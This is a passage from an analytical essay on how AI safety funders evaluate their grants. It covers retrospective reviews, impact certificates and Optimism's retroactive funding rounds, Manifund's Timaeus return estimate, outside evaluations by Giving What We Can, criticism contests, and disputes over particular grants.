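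| Manifund's list of successes, 2026 | Staff, with an AI model's ranking | None stated | 7 of 201 projects | Discussed for some |
| Astral Codex Ten on ACX Grants, 2025 | The funder, mostly from grantees' reports | The funder's memory of its hopes | 73 entries, 17 without an update | Discussed but rarely estimated |
| Open Philanthropy's check-ins, as Davis described them in 2018 | The staff member handling the grant | Recorded predictions, where they existed | Most current grants, but few published | Discussed in some published cases |

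Sempere and Alexander both found that grantees with a track record did better. In the LTFF's portfolio, these grantees had already done the kind of work they proposed, and in Alexander's they had recognised credentials and worked in conventional ways. The agreement is some evidence that a track record predicts success, but part of it may come from how the grants were reviewed. Established people leave more public evidence of their work and write better progress reports, so a reviewer relying on either will find more of their achievements.

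Even if the pattern is real, funders shouldn't necessarily back more established people. Alexander was uneasy that one of his best grantees, an animal welfare group, had already received money from Open Philanthropy, and he couldn't tell whether his own grant had made much difference. A fund that chose only such grantees would improve its success rate but might lower its counterfactual value.

### What larger funders have published

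The LTFF, Manifund and ACX reviews cover programmes that spent about $9 million in total, including many grants outside AI safety. Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at roughly $400 million in 2025 alone. Coefficient Giving's closest thing to a recent retrospective is its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), in which Alexander Berger lists the organisation's biggest successes across all causes. On AI safety, he writes that Coefficient Giving "jumpstarted" the field from 2015.

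Berger's main example is MATS, which began as a side project at Stanford and received its first Coefficient Giving grant, for $250,000, in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger discloses that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025. The growth is impressive, but Berger doesn't say in the letter how many similar side projects Coefficient Giving funded at the time or what became of them, so readers can't work out how often such grants succeeded.

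In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Berger described the view that the upside of hits-based grants can outweigh "the lack of learning and adjustment over time". That may be right about a portfolio's expected value, but a funder that doesn't learn from its results can't find out whether the upside is as large as it assumed.

Other funders' reports are briefer. Longview Philanthropy gave one line to each of eight grants that its Emerging Challenges Fund made in 2023, with fuller updates in a separate report. None of the lines mentions a disappointment, and one, "Supplemented research funding for GCBRs" (global catastrophic biological risks), describes only how the money was used. The fund favoured projects whose benefits were easy to explain, so it may have had fewer failures than a more speculative fund. The Emerging Challenges Fund is closing in 2026, and Longview has promised a final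 report on its grants later in the year (*Emerging Challenges Fund*).

The LTFF collected progress reports from its grantees every six months, which could have supported a much better review than Sempere's searches did. In *Review of past grants*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member of the fund's staff said the fund had commissioned some retrospective work but was unhappy with the results. The staff member wanted to evaluate technical research, governance, communications and other areas separately, and thought this should be a priority for the next six months. The fund appears not to have published such an evaluation.

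Cost is a weak reason for large funders to skip retrospective evaluations. One participant in that discussion suggested spending 2% of the LTFF's grant money on outside evaluation, or about $800 for an average grant of about $40,000. Sempere's later comparison of Open Philanthropy's grants took at most 4.9 hours per grant, including several people's time, so $800 would pay evaluators more than $160 an hour. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025, worth $157 million. At 4.9 hours per grant, a first review of 200 grants would take about 980 hours, or half a year of one person's work. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers are short of time, but an outsider with access to the files could do most of the review.

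## Impact certificates and retroactive funding

The reviews described so far came after funders had spent their money, and they rarely changed what anyone earned. In retroactive funding, a funder reviews finished work, decides what it was worth and pays for it. If people expect these payments, investors have a reason to finance promising work early in return for a share of the later payment.

*Certificates of impact* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a way to trade such shares. Anyone who does something good can issue a certificate for it and sell it. A buyer should pay as much as, in hindsight, they would have paid to make the work happen. For example, investors could finance a malaria vaccine and sell their certificates to a philanthropist if the vaccine works. Christiano acknowledges that some people would do the work anyway and that their certificates would sell for the same price as everyone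 else's, so buyers would sometimes pay for things with no counterfactual value. *Why certificates?* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) makes the case for a small trial called the Impact Purchase.

The idea reached a much larger funder through Vitalik Buterin's *Retroactive Public Goods Funding* (2021), written with the team behind Optimism. Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, on which Optimism's network is built. The proposal starts from the claim that it's "easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful". Startup investors can sell their shares when a company succeeds, but people who fund free software have no equivalent way to profit. Buterin suggested that a panel of 20 to 50 experienced contributors provide one by rewarding projects that had already proved useful. Projects could issue tradable tokens. If the panel awarded $50,000 to a project with 1,000 tokens,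 it would offer to buy any token for $50, and it could raise the offer later.

### One transaction

An investor's expected profit is

p × s × V − I

where p is the chance of success, s is the investor's share of the certificate, V is what the final buyer pays for the whole certificate if the project succeeds, and I is the investment.

Suppose an investor pays $10,000 for half of a certificate, and a later funder will pay $60,000 for the whole certificate if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. An investor who sees a 40% chance of success expects a profit of 0.4 × 0.5 × $60,000 − $10,000 = $2,000, and would break even at a one-in-three chance. A grantmaker who sees only a 10% chance would value the project at $6,000 and reject it. The project still gets the investor's money, and the grantmaker pays only if it succeeds.

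This can be expensive for the grantmaker. If it had believed the project had a 40% chance of success, a direct grant of $10,000 would have bought $24,000 of expected value. With the certificate, it pays $60,000 for $60,000 of value, and the gains go to the investor and the founder. The arrangement is worthwhile only if investors find good projects that the grantmaker would have missed, or if the prospect of a reward leads people to do work they otherwise wouldn't.

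To break even on average, an investor who buys the whole certificate of a project with a 2% chance of success must receive at least 50 times the investment if the project succeeds. Retroactive funding can therefore support speculative projects only if final buyers pay far more for their successes than for ordinary ones.

### Optimism's rounds

Optimism has run by far the largest trial of retroactive funding. It paid mostly in its own token, OP. The third round's 30 million OP was worth about $90 million, according to Gitcoin's *Optimism RetroPGF 3* (2024). Most voters were trusted community members known as badgeholders.

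| Round | Total paid | Recipients | Voting method | Top recipient's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2021) | $1M | 58 | 22 voters; extra votes for the same project cost more | 3 times the 25th-placed project's |
| 2 (2023) | 10M OP | 195 | Average of 69 voters' allocations | About 4 times the average |
| 3 (2023–24) | 30M OP | 501 | Median allocation; a project needed 17 votes | 15 times the median |
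| 4 (2024) | 10M OP | Over 200 | Voters chose metrics instead of projects | 38 times the median |
| 5 (2024) | 8M OP | 79 | 111 voters, each judging one category | 2.5 times the median |

When people voted on projects, they spread the money widely. Cervone reports in *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)* that 80% of voters in the fifth round gave something to every project in their category. The lowest-ranked project received 37,000 OP and the highest 235,000. An investor could therefore expect more from a dull project certain to come last, which would receive 37,000 OP, than from a speculative one with a 10% chance of coming first and a 90% chance of getting nothing, which would receive 23,500 OP on average.

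Flat payments also reward applicants for splitting their work into several applications. Upnode received 62,000 OP in the third round and 285,000 OP for three applications in the fifth. The award to Protocol Guild, which shares its money among more than 100 developers, fell from 663,000 OP to 223,000 OP. The two rounds had different rules and covered different work, so splitting may not explain all of these changes.

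In hindsight, evaluators found it easier to agree on which projects were better than on how much better they were. Experts in the fifth round largely agreed on the top projects but not on how much funding they deserved, much like Sempere's six researchers. Open Source Observer's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* draws the same conclusion from several rounds. The organisation supplied data for the voting, and Cervone is one of its founders. After seeing both allocations, about 80% of voters who answered a survey preferred the experts'.

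Judging finished work also takes knowledge that voters may lack. One nominee in the first round was a Chinese-language website about Ethereum. According to *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021), essentially none of the 22 voters both read Chinese and knew the Chinese Ethereum community well enough to tell whether the site was excellent or had any visitors. By the third round, voters had more than 600 projects to judge. Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* (2024) describes applicants lobbying voters to reach the 17 votes they needed, and voters complaining of a popularity contest.

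Optimism's fourth round avoided some of this by having voters choose measures of impact, such as the fees a project's users generated. A formula then set the payments. *Retro Funding 4* reports that the average time spent voting fell from 16 hours to 2, and that the top fifth of applicants received about 70% of the money. This distribution is closer to the heavy-tailed payments that speculative projects need. But voters worried that projects could inflate simple measures, and some chose logarithmic scales without understanding them. On a plain logarithmic scale, a project with 10,000 transactions earns only a third more than one with 1,000. AI safety funders would also struggle to copy the method, because no public ledger records how much a research project reduced risk.

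Another reason payments are an imperfect record of value is that voters disagreed about whether need should count. *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* gives the example of a developer with a 50% chance of a reward and a 30% chance of success elsewhere. If voters ignore success elsewhere, the developer has a 35% chance of ending up with nothing. If they favour people who haven't succeeded elsewhere, that chance falls to 20%. The lower risk may persuade a cautious person to do the work, but the payment then partly reflects the recipient's finances.

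### Whether the payments changed anything

Retroactive funding is supposed to influence what people build before they are paid. Optimism's *RetroPGF2* (2023) acknowledges that many recipients in the second round were surprised to get money, so the programme can't have had much of this effect at first. After five rounds, Open Source Observer still had no data showing that retroactive funding produced better results than other methods. That admission is more credible because the organisation wanted the programme to continue.

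Later evidence is weaker than it looks. Open Source Observer's *S7 onchain builders* reports that in the first half of 2025, the value of assets held in funded projects grew while the value in unfunded projects fell. But Optimism had used the same measure to decide which projects to reward, so funded projects would tend to look better even if the funding had no effect.

It would be fairer to compare applicants who narrowly cleared the third round's 17-vote cutoff with those who narrowly missed it, although lobbying may have pushed some persistent applicants over it.

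In January 2026, Optimism paused the programme for at least a year. Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) explains that it wanted to concentrate on its core software and that coordinating many outside teams had been inefficient. Optimism had reserved about 775 million OP for future rounds and said it might use some or all of it for other purposes. In June it also suspended the Citizens' House, whose members had voted on the awards, according to Optimism's *Governance Update #12*. Optimism's business had changed, so the pause isn't clear evidence against retroactive funding. But it showed how much people who had started work in 2025, hoping for a reward in 2026, depended on a single buyer.

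### What happened to certificate investors

Optimism rewarded projects directly, while Scott Alexander and the team at Manifund tested retroactive funding with investors, on a much smaller scale. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results* describes the first trial, in 2023. Investors put $33,220 into 18 forecasting projects, at prices that valued the projects at about $45,000 in total. Six months later, five judges valued each project, and Alexander offered to buy the certificates at the median valuation.

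The medians added up to $21,125, and only one project made its investors a profit. Alexander and Austin Chen then raised their offers for two favourites, which brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three. Together, the certificates were still worth about 31% less than investors' prices had implied. This shortfall is weak evidence that investors predicted badly, because the organisers had capped their spending in advance and some investors may have been happy to donate.

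The best investment returned 25 times its cost. One person paid $300 for the entire certificate of a class on rationality at the University of Maryland. The class drew 60 students instead of the expected 10, and the judges valued it at $7,500. The return depended on the low price as well as the good result. At a price of $3,000, the same class would have returned 2.5 times the investment. Because the investor owned the whole certificate, the founder was due none of the $7,500.

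The judges disagreed most about a project to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India. One judge recommended $50,000, more than twice what the others assigned to all 18 projects combined. The median was $1,000, whereas the average would have been at least $10,000. Using the median protects the buyer from one judge's mistake, but gives no extra reward for a success that only one judge recognises. The project was unfinished, so the judges still had to make partial predictions, which retroactive funding was meant to avoid. Alexander offered the project's backers either $1,000 immediately or a later valuation between $0 and $10,000.

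Investors and judges also wanted different things. The best-funded project received $8,000 to subsidise betting on a prediction market, and the judges couldn't see why it was needed. The judges later valued a forecasting news site at $6,000, but nobody had invested in it because its founder had priced it at $20,000. An ordinary grant covering the site's costs might have suited everyone. Alexander rated the trial 4 out of 10, and Manifund rated it 7.

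Further trials didn't strengthen the case. Manifund paid $16,000 to 12 projects for Manifold's users and found that the best ones had received no money from investors, so a simple prize would have worked as well. In the 2024 round of ACX Grants, investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects that Alexander had not funded directly. They bought roughly a quarter of the certificates, so final buyers would have to pay about $200,000 for investors to break even. About $17,000 of the investment came from small budgets that Manifund had given people to invest, so the round was a weaker test of what investors do with their own money. Five funders, including the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had agreed to consider buying successful projects in 2025, but no results appear to be public.

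By 2026 enthusiasm had faded. In *What happened to impact markets?*, Manifund's co-founder recalls proposing a session on the subject at a conference where Christiano and Alexander were speakers, and getting no sign-ups. Small trials "didn't pan out" because the complications weren't worth it for so little money. The co-founder still calls impact markets the best known system for coordinating philanthropy at scale, but suggests that many charitable founders set up ordinary companies instead, so that early funders can own shares and large funders can pay prizes or buy in at a higher price. This would settle who owns what, but someone would still have to pay for the results. For now, Manifund plans to demonstrate the idea with imaginary dollars.

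### A 53-fold return on Timaeus

One such demonstration concerns Timaeus, the AI safety research group that Manifund's regrantors funded in 2023. Manifund (2026) asks what that early money would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors and $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
2. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.
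3. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. Geoffrey Irving may deserve much of the credit for the grant, so Manifund assigned only 20% of it, or $32 million, to Timaeus.
4. Dividing $32 million by $599,700 gives a return of 53 times, which turns $143,000 into $7.6 million.

That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for regranting up to then. The result is proportional to the 20% figure.

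| Share of the grant credited to Timaeus | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 times | $1.9M |
| 10% | 27 times | $3.8M |
| 20% | 53 times | $7.6M |
| 50% | 133 times | $19.1M |

The regrant covers the whole $5.2 million if Timaeus deserves at least 14% of the credit. Giving it 20% would not be excessive, given the make-up of the founding team.

The comparison with a startup is a bigger problem. An investor's return depends on what the whole company is worth, not on how much it raises. Manifund estimates Timaeus's value from the amount it raised by assuming that it would have sold the same share of itself every year. If the 2026 grant bought a share twice as large as the 2023 donations did, the return halves. New shares also dilute old ones. If each yearly round from 2024 to 2026 had created new shares equal to 20% of the resulting total, the early funders would have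 kept 0.8³ ≈ 51% of their original stake. Their $7.6 million would shrink to $3.9 million, which is less than the regranting budget.

Treating all of 2023 as one funding round distorts the result in the other direction. Manifund's regrantors gave first and the Survival and Flourishing Fund followed later that year, yet both get the same 53-fold return. Manifund therefore gets no credit for giving a few months earlier, even though the case is presented as a lesson in donating early.

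Even with perfect share prices, the calculation would measure what a later funder was willing to spend on future work. The $160 million is a cost, and Resolution still has to turn it into useful research. Someone buying a certificate as Christiano imagined would ask what they would have paid for the research Timaeus had already done, and Coefficient Giving has not publicly put a price on that research. Its grant does show that a well-informed funder thought highly of the combined team, but that opinion is a forecast of the team's future work.

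The calculation also leaves out what would have happened without the regrant, which Richardson thought was probably a later start. If the regrant brought everything forward by four months, it added about 7% of the total value at CAIS's discount rate of 20% a year. Even if Timaeus's work was worth $32 million, the regrant would have added only $2.3 million, which is an excellent return on $143,000 but well short of the cost of the programme.

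### When funders follow one another

Later funding is weaker evidence when it depends on earlier funding. Manifund says two regrantors' public comments probably helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Those comments may have contained real information about the researchers. But if each funder treats the previous one's support as a reason to give, three grants may rest on one person's judgement.

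Suppose 20% of early projects are good. If later funders judge independently, they support 60% of the good projects and 10% of the others, so a project with later funding has a 60% chance of being good. If they copy earlier funders, they still support 60% of the good projects but also 50% of the others, and the chance falls to 23%, only slightly above the original 20%. Copying would also raise the early funder's apparent returns, because more of its projects would get later funding.

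Manifund suggests that donors consider who has made the best returns when deciding where to give. If donors measured returns by later funding, regrantors would gain influence by guessing what Coefficient Giving will support next. That conflicts with the aim of finding projects that large funders overlook. A cheap project that answers its question and closes would have a return of zero, as would a valuable one that large funders avoid for political reasons.

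Manifund also chose Timaeus after seeing which of its projects had raised the most remarkable sum. Suppose 201 grants were all equally good bets, with a median return of 0.1 times the money and luck that typically moved each result up or down by a factor of ten. The best would typically return about 50 times the money, so one 53-fold return is weak evidence of skill. To assess skill, Manifund would have to calculate every regrant's return by the same rule.

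### Objections to paying afterwards

The most practical objection is that there are too few final buyers. Manifund found them the hardest participants to recruit, because most donors want their money to pay for new work. Investors know that once a project is finished, a buyer can save money by refusing to buy, without changing anything about the project. In the earlier example, if there were a 50% chance that the buyer would keep its promise, the investor would expect to get back $6,000 of the $10,000.

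A funder can answer this by legally committing money in advance, which is a stronger promise than Optimism's reserve of tokens. It can also build a reputation by paying reliably, though that takes years. Large, flexible grants to organisations that have done well provide some of the same encouragement without certificates. Manifund's co-founder thinks Coefficient Giving already makes such grants, but they don't repay the people who funded the organisations first.

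A second objection is that the final judgement may reward luck or fame. Buyers are as prone to outcome bias as anyone else. Paying for lucky results needn't spoil the incentive, because investors can't predict luck and it averages out over many projects. Rewarding fame is a more serious problem, because investors can predict it and will prefer projects that are easy to publicise. Expert judges and narrower categories should help, and the results of Optimism's fifth round suggest that experts at least distinguish more sharply between projects.

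Waiting longer would also improve the judgement. A commenter in *When will ACX 2025 grant applications open?* objected that investors in some projects were only guessing how grantmakers with much the same information would rate those projects a year later. But investors want compensation for waiting. If they require 10% a year, a buyer who waits seven years has to pay almost twice as much as one who buys immediately.

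The most important objection for AI safety is that investors aren't charged for the harm a project does. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 50% chance of doing 150 units of harm. On average it does 25 units of harm, so nobody should start it. But if a buyer pays $1,000 per unit of good and nothing for harm, the certificate has an expected payout of $50,000, and investors will gladly finance the project.

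*Being an individual alignment grantmaker* describes one proposed remedy, in which buyers value a project at no more than the good that people expected from it beforehand. The buyer would then pay nothing for the project above, even if it turned out well. But this requires the buyer to work out what people should have expected, the kind of prediction that retroactive funding was meant to replace. It could also remove the reward for hits. A harmless project with a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good has an expected value of 10 units. If the buyer pays for at most 10 units, and only when the project succeeds, investors can expect payment for just 1 unit on average.

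Screening out dangerous projects before anyone can invest in them would preserve the reward for successful projects. But the organisers would have to judge the risks in advance, as an ordinary grantmaker does, and for much AI safety research, experts disagree about whether the work helps or harms.

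## Outside review and criticism of AI safety funders

Funders benefit when their grants look good, so donors may want a judgement from someone who doesn't. Outsiders have judged grantmakers in four main ways, which differ in what the reviewer can see and why they do the review.

| Form | What the reviewer can see | Usual motive |
|---|---|---|
| Invited evaluation | Private files that the funder agrees to share | Advising donors |
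| Prize for criticism | Mostly what the funder has published | Money, and the funder's attention |
| Analysis of a public grant database | Names, amounts, dates and short descriptions | Concern about the funder's priorities |
| Unsolicited criticism | Public information and any personal dealings with the funder | Often a grievance or a disagreement about strategy |

### An invited evaluation

In 2023, Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, evaluated the LTFF and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund. It was deciding whether to recommend them and how to divide the money in a new fund of its own.

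Longview shared some private information with Giving What We Can on every grant its Emerging Challenges Fund had made, and almost the full case for several of them (Townsend, 2023, *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*). It also shared reasoning behind six of its past grants or investigations, internal process documents and an annotated list of advisers. Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation it evaluated, and planning and correspondence took up much of that time.

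One of the two grants the report describes in detail came from the Emerging Challenges Fund. Longview had consulted two well-qualified independent advisers about it and made some of the money conditional on the first year's performance. Townsend found no significant gaps in the reasoning, but had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises because the subject was too technical.

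The other was an older Longview grant to an organisation that Townsend knew. Longview had forecast the grantee's results but hadn't thoroughly checked its forecasts. Townsend checked them against public information and found that the grantee had done at least as well as Longview expected. This check covered results as well as reasoning, but for only one grant. Townsend also noticed that the write-up included nothing negative about the people involved. Giving What We Can saw only one grant that Longview had thoroughly considered but not funded, so it learned little about how Longview rejects projects.

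Giving What We Can recommended both funds and split its new fund's budget equally between them. Townsend thought that Longview's processes needed less improvement than the LTFF's, but didn't conclude that Longview's grants were more cost-effective. Giving What We Can found that the LTFF had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, but responded slowly and kept thin records of its reasoning, mainly because it had struggled to keep up with applications. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former chair, the fund received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023.

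The recommendation means less than "top-rated" suggests. Giving What We Can first planned to ask whether an evaluator reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities, but outside reviewers said that nobody could claim to meet that standard if it were taken literally. Giving What We Can instead required only that it knew of no clearly better option among those it had evaluated, which in this cause area were just these two funds.

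Giving What We Can also disclosed a conflict of interest. It had started the Emerging Challenges Fund, asked Longview to run it and written the fund's public grant reports, though it gave up that work partway through the evaluation. Townsend criticises those reports for leaving out the arguments against grants that Longview had considered internally. This criticism and the decision, in the same round, not to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' recommendations are some evidence of Giving What We Can's candour.

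The findings went out of date before anyone replaced them. Giving What We Can listed re-evaluating both funds among its next priorities in *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025), but both announced their closure in 2026. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can explains that the old evaluation doesn't apply to the LTFF's successor, which has a new team and a different scope. Giving What We Can approached eight potential evaluators and funds in 2026, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for an evaluation. The LTFF's successor has agreed to one in early 2027.

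Giving What We Can advises ordinary donors, so it concentrates on funds they can give to, which are a small part of AI safety philanthropy. The Emerging Challenges Fund gave away a little over $3.5 million in four years, according to Longview Philanthropy, and some of that went to work on pathogens and nuclear weapons. Coefficient Giving expects to commit nearly 300 times that amount to AI safety in 2026 alone.

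### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Prizes can attract critics whom a funder wouldn't have thought to invite. In its 2022 Change Our Mind contest, GiveWell asked for critiques of its cost-effectiveness analyses and awarded $20,000 to each of two winning entries. Noah Haber examined how GiveWell handles uncertainty, including its exposure to the optimizer's curse, and Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present examined its analysis of water treatment. GiveWell also gave $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute, whose earlier critique of GiveWell's deworming analysis had inspired the contest. GiveWell estimated that it would have directed a few million dollars less to deworming if it had known sooner about the problem the Institute had identified.

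In 2023, Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest awarded $225,000 to six essays on when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that interest rates would be higher if markets expected transformative AI soon. The other went to Quintin Pope, who disputed an argument, based on human evolution, that AI systems will suddenly escape control. Most of the winners gave reasons to expect slower progress or less danger. If the judges had found them fully convincing, the organisation might have moved money out of AI safety, but it doesn't appear to have reported changing any grants as a result.

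A contest can also affect entrants' careers. Zach Freitas-Groff, who won a second prize, now investigates AI grants at Longview, though the prize may have had nothing to do with that. A funder could make a contest's effect on its grants easier to see by recording its estimates before reading the entries and saying which decisions depend on those estimates.

GiveWell did something similar with criticism from its own staff. In 2023 it had them look for flaws in its case for its four top charities. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (Clark, 2025) reports that they found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. GiveWell thought fixing these could move $5 million to $40 million from some grants to others in 2024, out of a total of about $325 million. It later published a comparison of this estimate with what changed.

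Contestants usually can't see a funder's private data, which limits what they can find. A close reading of GiveWell's spreadsheets, for example, probably wouldn't have exposed the faulty monitoring of its chlorine dispensers.

### What a grant database can show

Anyone can add up a funder's published grants. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, which took a few hours, does this for Open Philanthropy's grants on risks from advanced AI. It excludes policy grants and sorts the rest by research area. Of the $28 million Open Philanthropy had granted for technical AI safety in 2024, 68% was for evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do or how they behave. Most of those grants came from a single request for proposals on benchmarks.

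Funding for everything else had fallen steeply.

| Year | Technical grants other than evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

The author worried that evaluations would reveal when dangerous systems had arrived without stopping anyone from building them. A breakdown by category is good evidence for this kind of concern because it shows how much of a portfolio depends on one route to impact. If developers and governments ignore evaluation results, many of these grants will fail together.

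But the 68% figure could reflect a fall in Open Philanthropy's other spending rather than a sudden enthusiasm for evaluations. The projection implies about $23 million for evaluations for all of 2024. If Open Philanthropy had spent the same amount on them in 2023, their share that year would have been only 35%.

The totals are also rough. The author classified most grants by name alone and says there are definitely errors. The 2024 figure was a projection, so one large grant late in the year could have changed it considerably. Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2024 is $168 million, six times the author's, though it also covers security and a broader range of fieldbuilding. The decline didn't last, since Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made $157 million of grants in 2025.

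Categories can also obscure what the money eventually pays for. The author counted fieldbuilding as an investment in the future, separate from "direct" safety research. Yet Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* says that graduates of the training programmes it funds have contributed to interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally), which the author counts as direct. A grant's category may also reveal little about its risks. Another outsider pointed out that at least two of the benchmark grants went to professors who were building more capable AI agents.

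A grants database contains only the grants a funder made and published. It can't show whether the funder turned down good proposals in other areas or received very few, although the two problems would call for different remedies.

### The video game that didn't appear

In July 2022 the LTFF gave Lone Pine Games $100,000 to develop and market a video game about the "stop button problem", the worry that an AI system will resist being switched off because that would prevent it from achieving its goal. Almost two years later, in 2024, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum searched for the game and could find no trace of it. The company's only release was a city-building game from 2020, which it had since abandoned.

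The critic argued that even a finished game would have added little to existing YouTube videos on the subject, and that the money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives. The critic also said that many other grants were as bad or worse, but didn't list them. EA Funds staff asked for the list so that they could compare it with grantees' progress reports.

Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who was the grant's main evaluator, agreed that it looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. He defended the original decision as a high-variance bet made when money was plentiful and good projects were hard to find. He said that most software startups produce nothing, and that $100,000 buys only two to five months of a competent engineer's time at market rates. He objected most strongly to the critic's claim that donors expected analysis comparable to GiveWell's. He replied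 that no such analysis exists for work on the long-term future, and told donors who wanted that level of rigour not to give to the LTFF.

Habryka was right that nobody can estimate the game's effect on existential risk the way GiveWell estimates deaths from malaria. Another fund manager added that the LTFF's average grant was about $40,000, while GiveWell's was over $5 million. If both spent the same time per dollar, an LTFF grant would get only eight hours for every 1,000 spent on a GiveWell grant.

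The fund could have checked whether the game existed without using GiveWell's methods. One commenter distinguished between two risks that the debate had treated as one. Nobody can predict whether a game will change how people think about AI, so it is normal for a speculative grant to fail in that way. Whether a paid developer will produce a game at all should be much more predictable. The LTFF could have paid in stages, as it had with other grants. EA Funds staff accepted that this might have been a good idea, but estimated that agreeing on milestones could easily double the time it takes to evaluate an application. If the fund had held back $50,000 until it saw a working prototype, and there was a 30% chance that none would appear, it would have saved an expected $15,000, enough to pay for many extra hours of evaluation.

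The fund managers also disagreed about how valuable a successful game would have been. One cited a game about an AI that makes paperclips. It attracted over 450,000 players in 11 days but, as far as the manager knew, had almost no traceable effect on AI safety. Habryka knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through the game and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. A survey of AI safety researchers could help settle this, and its results would apply to other proposals for educational games.

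The comparison with saving children's lives is relevant to donors, who can choose between the LTFF and a global health charity, but it isn't a fair criticism of the fund's managers, who had promised to spend the money on the long-term future. One grant chosen because it failed is also very weak evidence about the fund's other grants. The critic's proposal to review all the grants thoroughly was more useful, and several LTFF supporters also wanted such a review.

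### Whether grantmakers lack the right experience

In June 2025 the director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, published a broader attack on how AI safety funders make decisions. CAIP was closing for lack of money after several of those funders had turned it down, so he had both first-hand knowledge of how they treat applicants and an obvious grievance. He sent the five funders he criticised an advance copy and made factual corrections.

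The director searched LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies for people on the funders' AI safety teams who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He found essentially none at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF or the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He argued that grantmakers in AI governance can't make up for this by learning on the job, because they get so little feedback on which grants worked.

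In his view, they had failed to learn to score applications against written criteria. He had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services. In one, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the less measurable qualities, and the organisers published the results. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, cited doubts about CAIP's "political aptitudes" when rejecting it, but gave no score and did not explain how it had judged them.

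The funders had several replies. One grantmaker worried that advocacy groups would game explicit targets, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. An LTFF manager said that the fund deliberately included people with different principles, so it had no universal criteria. The LTFF scored applications from −5 to +5, but each score was an overall judgement. Another LTFF manager had once suggested comparing grants by how many millionths of a chance of doom they prevented, but later concluded that such estimates were too hard to get right.

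The director's evidence about experience is stronger than his evidence about reasoning. A vague rejection letter doesn't show that the funder reasoned poorly. Longview's letter to CAIP gave almost no reasons, but when Townsend looked at Longview's files on other grants, many contained expert opinions, forecasts and explicit arguments against the grant. Townsend did find that Longview had no standard measure of a grant's value and no fixed bar for funding. Longview said it made few enough grants to rank them directly against one another, and Townsend found this persuasive.

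Formal scoring also has a mixed record. The US National Institutes of Health has used it for decades, and its reviewers still disagree about which of the strongest applications are best. The homelessness rubric worked with outcomes that people can count, such as apartments. Grantmakers in AI governance lack feedback, which makes it hard for them to learn and hard to know how many points to give a meeting with a senator.

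Written criteria would still help applicants avoid proposals that a funder would never support. They would also help outside critics. CAIP's director believed that funders favoured researchers over advocates because most grantmakers had been researchers. If funders scored proposals from both groups on the same criteria and kept the scores, an auditor could check whether this was true.

The director estimated that a funder giving away $100 million a year could spend $600,000, about half a percent of its grants, on designing and explaining its criteria. A cheaper test would be to hire two or three experienced foundation staff to score past applications without seeing the decisions. If their choices closely matched the funder's, adding mainstream experience would probably change its decisions little. If they didn't, the funder would have specific disagreements to investigate.

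### The unpublished studies of MATS

In 2026 a dispute arose over existing evaluations that outsiders can't read. It began when Ryan Kidd of MATS, replying to the audit of 17 training programmes, said that Coefficient Giving had made detailed internal studies of MATS. Other participants asked Coefficient Giving to publish the studies, or called for an independent "GiveWell for AI safety".

The internal studies may well be better than anything an outsider could produce, because Coefficient Giving funds MATS and can ask it for information it wouldn't publish. But Coefficient Giving also has reasons to want a favourable answer, since it counts MATS among its biggest successes and its chief executive's wife works there. Outsiders can't tell how well the studies dealt with the audit's question about what MATS's fellows would have done without the programme.

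Whether access matters more than independence depends on the decision. Suppose a funder's staff typically misjudge a programme's value by 1 unit in either direction, and also overrate every programme they fund by 1 unit. Suppose also that an outsider with less information typically misjudges the value by 2 units but has no bias.

| Typical error | Funder's staff | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one programme | √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 | 2 |
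| Difference between two programmes | √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 | √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 |
| Average value of ten programmes | √(1²/10 + 1²) ≈ 1.0 | √(2²/10) ≈ 0.6 |

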